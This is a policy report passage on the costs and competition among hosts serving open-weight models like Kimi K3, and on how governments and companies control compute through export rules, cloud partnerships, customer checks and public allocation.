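8.192 × $3 + $15 = $39.58 per million output tokens, including their input

Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA B300 Pricing* (2026) estimates that a B300 server costs $550,000 to $650,000. The example below spreads $600,000 over four years, or $150,000 a year, and assumes another $100,000 a year for electricity, space, repairs and staff. The first two rental prices are medians from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), and the Amazon price is from Thunder Compute.

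| How the user gets the server | Cost per year | Per million output tokens, 10% use | Per million output tokens, full use | Output needed to match Moonshot's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it | $250,000 | $144 | $14 | 6.3 billion tokens a year |
| Reserves it at $5.02 per chip-hour | $352,000 | $202 | $20 | 8.9 billion |
| Rents on demand at $9.32 | $653,000 | $375 | $38 | 16.5 billion |
| Rents on demand from Amazon at $17.80 | $1.25 million | $717 | $72 | 31.5 billion, more than the server can produce |

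An owner therefore needs about 17,300 requests of this size a day to beat Moonshot's price. That volume would keep the server 36% busy, while an office that used it at full speed for forty hours a week would reach only 24%. A hospital that couldn't tolerate a breakdown would need a second server, which would roughly double the required volume.

A public data centre has the same problem on a larger scale. The $250 million that the example project set aside for a year of serving would reserve about 710 of these servers, which would have to be busy just over half the time to do as much work as the same money would buy from Moonshot. Older chips would make each token much more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs H200 Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of serving K3 at $0.11 per million tokens on B300s and $4.85 on H200s, an older Nvidia chip that could handle only about one request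 at a time in this test.

The $0.11 is so low because it counts every token, including input that the server has already processed. An agent usually resends the whole conversation at each step, and the host can reuse its earlier work through caching. Umans cleared its caches before each round, and its server handled about 630 tokens of all kinds per chip each second. SemiAnalysis replayed real programming sessions in *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) and reached 6,083. Caching also helps API customers, because Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million cached tokens. If 90% of the input were cached, the price of the work in the example would fall from $39.58 to $19.67. An owner would then need twice the volume to break even, but the server could also handle far more work.

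Speed also affects cost. SemiAnalysis found that sending each user 200 tokens a second cost $0.31 per million tokens, almost four times as much as sending 30 a second, because the chips could serve fewer people at once.

### How rival hosts push prices down

Hosts of the same weights sell nearly the same product. A customer can usually switch by changing an address and a password in its software, and OpenRouter can choose the cheapest host automatically. A host that charges much more than its costs will therefore lose customers to another that charges less. Hosts with idle chips also have a reason to cut prices, because they have already paid for the chips and gain from any request that covers its electricity. Doubleword's price list, *Kimi K3*, shows $15 per million output tokens for an immediate answer and $7.50 for one within 24 hours.

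K3 had seven hosts on OpenRouter at its release in July. In November, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* showed 19 hosts with 28 separate offers. The offers' shares of K3 tokens give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 910, the same concentration as eleven equal suppliers. Some hosts have more than one offer, so the index calculated by host is somewhat higher, but it is far below the 10,000 of a closed model that only its developer serves.

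Competition has lowered the price of input much more than the price of output. The cheapest input cost $0.153 per million tokens, compared with Moonshot's $3. Output prices ranged from $9.50 to $22.50, and 13 of the 28 offers still matched Moonshot's $15. Only about a fifth of K3's tokens went to hosts that charged less than $15 for output. The hosts with the lowest input prices seem to rely on caching. At the five hosts where customers paid least for input, at least 90% of it came from the cache.

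These prices weaken the case for owning a server to save money. At one host that charged $0.276 per million input tokens and $9.60 per million output tokens, the work in the earlier example would cost $11.86 per million output tokens, compared with $14 on a bought server, even one that is never idle. The host might lose money on a customer whose input it could never cache, so it might not offer that price for long.

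Moonshot's licence may help explain why K3's output prices have fallen so little. Under the licence, cloud platforms that resell models need a separate agreement if they have more than $20 million in yearly revenue, and Interconnected, a technology blog, says that almost all of them do. Moonshot can therefore ask most of K3's hosts for a share of their revenue. By comparison, GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence with no such condition. Z.ai launched it at $4.40 per million output tokens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page later listed a host at $2.00.

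The comparison doesn't prove that the licence is responsible. GLM-5.2 has about a quarter of K3's parameters, so more companies can afford to serve it. Some of its hosts also charge more than the launch price, and Umans charges $15 for K3's output even though it pays Moonshot nothing. Scarce chips may matter just as much as the licence. Still, a public funder that wants low prices should avoid licences that let the developer decide who may compete with it.

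### Why the same model differs between hosts

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gave the same tests to K3 at 11 hosts. K3's accuracy ranged from 95% to 101% of the reference version's. Part of that range is chance, because a host can't really improve on the same weights. Hosts differed more in input limits and availability. Databricks accepted about 205,000 tokens at a time, while the other ten accepted a million. OpenRouter's figures for individual offers show some answered every request over the previous three days, while one was available less than 90% of the time.

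A host can serve a lower-quality version of a model under the same name. It may run a compressed copy, such as QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which stores most of the weights at 2.5 bits and fits on one server with eight H200 GPUs. It may also limit how long the model reasons before answering. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Kimi K3 scores 46.9% at its highest reasoning setting and 25.0% at its lowest.

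Software faults are harder to notice. While LMSYS was adapting its program to K3, one version used a slightly wrong formula to calculate part of the model's working memory. The answers looked correct, but the memory gradually drifted from the correct values. The vLLM project warns that K3 occasionally writes a request to another program in a form that the serving software can't read, so the request comes back empty.

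Safeguards vary between hosts because each adds its own filters, or none. *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* (Govrin, 2026) reports that a GLM model's behaviour differed by 15 points between two hosts, and attributes the difference to their filters. Govrin runs a company in this field and doesn't name the test, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the explanation is plausible, so a buyer may learn little about K3's safety at one host from a test at another.

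A developer's signature lets users verify a model they download, but not what a remote host has loaded. A buyer should therefore specify the exact model version, number format, context length and filters in the contract. The buyer should also send the host a private set of test questions every week and compare the scores with those from a trusted copy. A sudden drop would suggest the host has changed something.

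### Location and legal control

A data centre in Germany is subject to German and EU law, but its owner may also have to obey another government. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a communications or cloud company subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored, if American authorities have a warrant or other legal order. The Act grew out of a dispute over whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The company can ask a court to cancel or narrow the order, and EU data protection law may forbid what the order requires.

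Encryption protects prompts less well than stored files, because a customer can encrypt a file and keep the key, but a model needs the unencrypted prompt to answer it. Some chips can process data in a protected area that the host can't easily inspect, though the customer has to trust the chip maker's design. A simpler protection is for the host not to keep prompts, since it can't hand over past records it doesn't have.

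Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, is designed to separate the service from its American owner. Amazon runs it through German companies with staff who live in the EU, keeps it separate from its other data centres, and says it could continue to operate without a connection to the rest of the world. This makes it harder for Amazon's American staff to reach customers' data. But an American parent still owns the German companies, and an American court might decide that the parent controls the data. A European-owned host with no American business would be much harder for that court to reach, even if it used the same chips.

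The CLOUD Act gives American authorities access to data, while the risk that they could switch off a service comes from export controls and sanctions. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that the main foreign reaction to the June order against Anthropic's Fable was fear of an American "kill switch". Open weights offer only partial protection. If a European ministry runs K3 on Amazon's machines, Moonshot can't shut the model down, but an order to Amazon could.

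The ministry can reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of the weights and arranging a second host under different legal control. It would need to reserve chips as well as sign a contract. In November 2026, Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 10% of B300 rental offers. The ministry could test the plan by moving a real service to the second host once a year.

The ministry has the most control when it runs the model on its own machines, because there is no outside host that a foreign court could give orders to. It also becomes responsible for repairs, security and misuse by its own staff. That responsibility is worth taking on for medical or military records, but probably not for translating public web pages.

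### Duties for hosts

Governments could ask hosts to check who their customers are, keep records and remove dangerous models. Each of these duties has a precedent in the rules for banks, telephone companies or websites. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who rent computing power.

Identity checks would make it easier to trace an attack and to stop banned users from returning under new names, but it is hard to decide whom to check. Checking only large customers would miss many attackers, because each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests needed only about $42 of computing. If everyone were checked, journalists and dissidents could no longer use the models anonymously, and there would be new stores of identity documents for criminals to steal. When requests come through a marketplace, the host may not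 know who the users are, so the marketplace would have to check them.

Storing records costs much less than reviewing them. At full use, the server in the earlier example handles about 160 billion tokens a year. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 640 gigabytes of text, less than half the size of K3's weights. If a filter flagged one request in a thousand and a person spent five minutes on each, reviewing the server's 17.4 million requests a year would take 1,450 hours. At $100,000 a year for a full-time reviewer, this would add about a third to the cost of a bought server. A large host could spread the cost of better filters over many servers, so the duty would favour hyperscalers over companies like Umans.

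Keeping records also creates the privacy risk that leads many customers to choose a different host. People give models medical, legal and commercial secrets, and a government or thief could obtain a year of these secrets at once. A short limit on how long records are kept, such as the 30 days Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users, would give investigators some time while limiting the harm from a leak.

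If commercial hosts had a duty to remove dangerous models, a regulator could warn all of them about one and set a deadline for taking it down. Hosts could identify exact copies by their hashes, but fine-tuned copies have different hashes, so hosts would have to ask customers where their modified models came from. A wrongful order could disable a hospital's software or suppress a competitor. The regulator should have to give its reasons in writing, allow a quick appeal and give essential services time to switch to another model.

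Like a ban on open weights, these duties would do little to stop someone who runs a model privately. Strict rules could even drive the most determined attackers to private machines, where no host would see their prompts.

A reasonable compromise would let most customers use a filtered model with few checks, but require anyone who wants the filters off for security or biology work to verify their identity. An organisation that runs a model only for its own staff would not have to run customer checks on them. Regulators could judge the rules by how often hosts' records help to solve attacks, and by how many small hosts leave the market. If hosts collected millions of identity documents and investigators rarely used them, the government should narrow the checks.

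## Deciding who controls computing power

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it takes chips, so whoever controls the chips keeps some influence over the model after its release. Several parties usually share that control, and a government that funds or regulates computing power may get only part of it.

### Four kinds of control

Suppose a Malaysian company buys Nvidia chips, installs them in its own data centre and rents them to a Chinese developer for five years. The Malaysian company owns the chips, but the developer decides what to run on them each day. The rental contract limits what the developer may use them for, and the US government decides whether Nvidia can send more.

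| Control | What the holder decides | Usual holder | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | Whether to sell, move or replace them | Hyperscalers | Existing leases |
| Allocating their time | Which work runs, and when | The owner, or a tenant with a long lease | The tenant may have to share the chips |
| Setting rules for customers | Who may use the chips and for what | The host, within the law | The host may not know what a customer is running |
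| Permitting export | Which countries and companies get chips | The US government, and others whose companies help make the chips | Smuggling, and little power over chips already delivered |

A customer with a long lease can have more control over computing power than the data centre's owner. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, expects much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. A government that bought one of these data centres now might not be able to use its chips until the 2030s.

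### Why governments can regulate compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for governing AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In Akimitsu's summary, they argue that compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by an extremely concentrated supply chain. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas nobody can take back a published training method. Inspectors can count chips and work out roughly how much training they can do. Few companies make the essential parts, so a government can control the supply by regulating a handful of them.

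Excludability has weakened the most. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency had begun to map these rentals after the release of Kimi K3.

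Counting operations also reveals less about a model than it did in 2024, because developers now get more from the same chips. The concentration of suppliers has weakened the least, although China is trying to replace American chips with its own.

Controlling access to compute is still a good way to limit who can train a frontier model, because training takes tens of thousands of chips, but it does little to limit who runs a finished one. Twenty H100s have enough memory to hold Kimi K3, and they use too little electricity for an inspector to notice.

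### Contracts between cloud companies and laboratories

Laboratories that own few chips depend on long contracts with cloud companies, many of which are also their investors. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of such partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The Commission had ordered all five companies to provide information about the partnerships.

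The study found that the cloud companies received shares in the laboratories and, in some cases, part of their revenue. The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. Some contracts gave the cloud company exclusive rights or a say in certain decisions. Cloud companies also gained access to models and confidential technical and business information. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a laboratory to change supplier and for other developers to get compute and skilled workers. They did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal.

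A cloud company can invest in a laboratory more cheaply than other investors can if the laboratory commits to spending the money on that company's cloud. Suppose the cloud company pays $5 billion for shares, the laboratory spends the whole sum on its services, and each dollar of service costs 60 cents to provide. The cloud company gets its $5 billion back as revenue and spends $3 billion on the service, so it has paid $3 billion for shares worth $5 billion. This advantage disappears when chips are scarce, because the company could have rented the same chips to another customer at full price.

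The companies have changed their terms considerably since the study.

| Partnership | Investment | Spending commitment | Exclusivity and access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | A stake of about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 | A further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032. An amendment in April 2026 made this right non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell through any cloud |
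| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion by the end of 2024, another $5 billion in April 2026, and up to $20 billion more | Over $100 billion in ten years | Amazon sells access to Claude, but so do its competitors |
| Google and Anthropic | $10 billion announced in April 2026, and up to $30 billion more, on top of earlier investments | Up to one million of Google's TPUs, under a deal from October 2025 | Google sells access to Claude alongside its own Gemini models |

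Exclusive supply deals have become less of a problem. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. That month Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion with Microsoft, which agreed in return to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The two best-known independent laboratories can now make several suppliers compete for their business.

Spending commitments have become much larger. Anthropic has committed to spend an average of over $10 billion a year with Amazon, about a third of its annualised revenue in early 2026. If its revenue fell, it might still owe the money. Small laboratories lack comparable bargaining power, and the largest customers may have already reserved the best chips.

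### What competition authorities have decided

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined all three partnerships and blocked none of them. It decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic as mergers, and reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025. Merger law applies only when one company gains a new degree of influence over another, and a laboratory can come to depend on a cloud company for most of its chips without their partnership meeting that test.

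The CMA was more critical of the cloud market as a whole. In its final decision of July 2025, it found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed supplier each year. It blamed technical barriers, fees for moving data out, and the terms on which Microsoft licensed its software to customers of rival clouds. It recommended an investigation that could have led to special rules for both companies. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted their promises to make switching easier, and chose Microsoft's business software for its next investigation.

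In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's strictest competition rules for large technology companies. It aimed to finish in about a year. From 12 January 2027, a separate EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud providers.

These measures should help an ordinary business more than an AI laboratory. A laboratory that has written its software for Google's TPUs must rewrite much of it to use Nvidia's chips, even if moving the data is free. None of the British decisions gives smaller developers the right to buy scarce chips on the same terms as OpenAI.

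### The American rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but generally not the rental of the same chips elsewhere. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, attributes this to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

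The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, mostly leaves that advice in place and regulates the supply of chips to data centres abroad. It has two main licence requirements.

The first rule depends on a data centre's customers. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. One that already had them must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing future supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case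 by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The second requirement depends on the destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. They still need a licence under the first requirement if they serve Chinese customers.

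"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. For a given chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000. Renting 760 H100s at the earlier price costs about $15 million a year. If they trained one model all year at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training a frontier model would take them ten years or more.

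Known rentals are far above the threshold. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. Tencent had 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech had about seven times the threshold if its chips were as fast as B200s.

The threshold applies to each data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which share resources and work as a single unit. A Chinese developer could rent slightly less than the threshold from each of ten unconnected companies, for a total of about 7,600 H100-equivalents. If it then trained one model across all ten companies' data centres, these might count as linked, but the companies might not know about one another.

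### What supporters and critics say

Supporters see the rule as closing an obvious gap. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, called the rule an important step. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told a Senate committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He also described remote access as a deliberate feature of the earlier policy.

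The largest remaining gap is in the United States. Selling a chip to an American data centre isn't an export, so the rule doesn't cover Chinese customers who rent there. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access comes from American data centres. Most of this is probably ByteDance, renting the equivalent of an estimated 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026 (range 10,000 to 200,000). The central estimate is at least 180 times the amount that requires a licence abroad. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still has a minority stake. American agencies can also monitor domestic data centres more easily than those abroad.

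Enforcing the rule may be harder than writing it. Konstantin Pilz, a co-author of that estimate, expects smugglers to move from Southeast Asia to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the government gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five, and did not show that new licences would work better than enforcing the old controls. BIS already struggled to check hardware exports, according to US government audits that Tan cites.

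The rule's origin also drew criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. Who wrote the rule matters because BIS has to interpret it and process the applications.

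For companies, the main problem is finding out who their customers' owners and users are. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked data centres. It also says some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. They won't know whether "case by case" means most applications succeed or most fail until BIS has decided some cases.

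### How much difference could strict controls make?

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares two policies. Under the looser one, the US government would let Chinese companies rent American chips through American hyperscalers. Under the stricter one, it would enforce limits on rental and smuggling and stop licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. The table gives Rhodium's estimates of how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030.

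| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States a larger lead in both columns, but this comparison assumes that they don't affect how fast China's own production grows. Opponents expect the controls to speed up that growth. If the controls turned slow growth into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, so the United States would have given up the rental income without extending that lead. The controls would still help for a few years, since Rhodium estimates that they would raise the 2027 lead from sixfold to twelvefold.

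Tan adds two drawbacks that these ratios don't include. China, which makes 93% of the world's rare-earth magnets, could retaliate by restricting their export. And Washington can cut off remote access only once, so using the threat now leaves less to bargain with in a crisis. However, a threat that nobody expects the government to carry out has little value, and a few years' delay matters most if AI is about to advance very quickly.

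### Checking customers and reporting large training runs

Other proposals would regulate the rental itself.

| | November 2026 rule | Remote Access Security Act | January 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Supply of chips to data centres abroad | Remote use of controlled chips | Foreign customers of American cloud companies |
| Covers data centres in the US? | No | Yes | Yes |
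| Trigger | 12 million TPP for companies from listed countries | BIS would decide | Any foreign account, with a further report for certain large training runs |
| Status | In force | Passed by the House of Representatives | Proposed by the Commerce Department |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would expand the legal definition of "export" to include remote access. BIS could then require licences for cloud rentals at home and abroad, but wouldn't have to. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) also calls for government oversight of cloud activity that affects national security.

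Besides requiring identity checks, the January 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A cloud company can spot a large training run without reading the customer's data. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $160 million, so it stands out on a bill. Training also keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and constantly exchanging data, while the load from ordinary users rises and falls.

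A customer could hide the run by splitting it among five cloud companies, each of which would charge $32 million. Tan also mentions shell companies that hide the real owner and private networks that disguise a user's location. Reports would therefore have to go to one office that could add them up and had enough staff to trace the payments.

The US government has already made customer checks a condition of some sales. In January 2026 it began to consider exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. The H100 and H200 are below that limit. Under the rule in the Federal Register, the buyer has to screen remote users, and the exporter has to list those from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A government can ask for this before a sale because the buyer wants the chips, but it has much less influence over a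 data centre that already has all the chips it needs.

Customer checks and export licences work best together. Governments can use licences to refuse chips to companies they distrust, and reports to learn what other customers do after delivery. Tan suggests concentrating these measures on customers already under sanctions and on clusters large enough to train a frontier model. This would spare most small customers but would miss those who only want to run or modify an existing model.

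### Sharing out public compute

Governments that own or rent chips have to decide who uses them. The EU's Large AI Grand Challenge, for example, chose four winners from 94 proposals in 2024 and gave each one 2 million GPU-hours on a European supercomputer and €250,000. The test budget of $1 billion would pay for about 88 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 44 awards of 2 million GPU-hours. Giving all 94 applicants the same amount would take 188 million GPU-hours, more than twice the supply.

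In merit review, which the EU used for this competition, experts rank the proposals. This favours good ideas, but it takes months, and reviewers may prefer well-known teams or projects like their own.

Quotas are quicker and simpler. If 10,000 researchers shared the 88 million hours equally, each would get 8,800 hours, enough to run one chip for a year. That is plenty for testing a small model, but a project like Olmo 3 would need the combined quotas of nearly 900 people.

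An auction gives chips to whoever will pay most, which discourages people from asking for more than they need. But it would also favour companies over universities and defeat the purpose of public compute. A fairer version would give each research group a budget of credits that it could spend only on computing. Groups could then bid more for urgent work and less for work that can run overnight.

Reserving shares of computing time protects users who would lose an open competition for it. The US Department of Energy reserves some of the time on its largest supercomputers. About 60% goes to an open international competition, up to 30% to projects that serve the department's own goals, and 10% to the laboratories' directors for urgent or exploratory work. A public AI facility could similarly reserve time for safety tests, work on languages with few speakers, and first-time applicants. If one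 group didn't use its share, the facility could auction the leftover hours.

These rules affect control of the facility as much as ownership does. If the same few institutions supply the reviewers and win most of the computing time, a public data centre can end up almost as closed as a private one. A steady fall in the number of first-time applicants would be an early sign of this.

### Training one model in many places

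Most ways of controlling compute rely on large training runs taking place in large data centres. If people could train a frontier model on chips scattered around the world, inspectors would have much less to look for.

The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training all the chips share their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the adjustments total 144 gigabytes if each is stored at 2 bytes. Sending them over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, so if each step takes 10 seconds of computing, the chips are idle 99% of the time.

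DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site train on its own for hundreds of steps before it shares the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, the chips in this example would work for 83 minutes and then sit idle for 19. Developers can shorten the idle time further by compressing the data they send. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

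Covenant-72B was the largest well-documented run of this kind over the public internet by spring 2026. Participants in several places trained its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the earlier formula, that took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

This is about one-fortieth of what GPT-4 used in 2022 and one-twentieth of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest internet-based training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models, but that their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. That seems unlikely, because the organisers would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, whose owners could earn more by renting them out elsewhere.

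Large companies also train models across several data centres joined by fast private cables, as Google did for its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023. This does little to weaken oversight, because one company owns the sites and a regulator can ask it about all of them.

Training spread across many sites doesn't yet undermine control of frontier training through data centres. The more immediate risk is that a developer could rent from ten medium-sized hosts, each below the reporting threshold. Covenant-72B suggests that such a run is technically possible. Governments could respond by adding up each customer's use across hosts, as a central reporting office would, and by monitoring chip sales as well as data centres.

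### Companies, one state or several

| Who controls compute | Price and choice | Security | Outside scrutiny | Spread of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Good for large customers, worse for small ones when chips are scarce | Strong reasons to protect their own property, weaker ones to refuse paying customers | Usually at the company's discretion | A few companies decide, but they compete |
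| One state | It can reserve chips for public use, or favour national companies | It can refuse chips and investigate abuse | Courts and legislators can help, but secrecy limits them | Weak, especially over foreign users |
| Several states | More places to buy, with slower decisions | They can close gaps between countries if all enforce the rules | More governments can inspect | Best, if no member can act alone |

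Companies that sell computing power have quickly expanded supply, and competition among them has given OpenAI and Anthropic a real choice of host. But the sellers have little reason to reserve chips for a university or to look closely at a customer who pays $100 million.

A single state can correct both faults, and the United States is best placed to do so for the rest of the world, but other countries are uneasy about that. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* finds that many now want full operational control of the clouds they use, and sometimes majority local ownership. The November rule gives them another reason for unease, because it exempts American companies in five countries from a licence that local companies need. A Malaysian cloud provider could lose customers to Amazon because Amazon can get chips faster.

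Control by several states would be harder to abuse. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies build AI infrastructure together. At the cost given earlier, one country with $1 billion could buy 17,000 to 24,000 H100-equivalents, and ten such countries could buy 170,000 to 240,000, about a tenth or more of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. They could place the chips in several countries and promise each member a share of the computing time, so that no host government could keep all the computing power for itself.

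Joint decisions also make it harder to act on a real danger. Suppose each of two governments has a 10% chance of wanting to cut off a customer for a bad reason, and a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous customer. If they judge independently and both have to agree, the chance of a wrongful cut-off falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of stopping a dangerous customer also falls, from 90% to 81%. The members could let any one government suspend a customer for two weeks and require a second to agree to anything longer.

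Such a coalition doesn't exist yet, and the United States has little reason to give up a power it can use alone. In the meantime, smaller countries can spread control by renting from hosts under more than one government, reserving some public compute for researchers, and asking for a written commitment on future chip supplies before they approve land and electricity for a foreign data centre.
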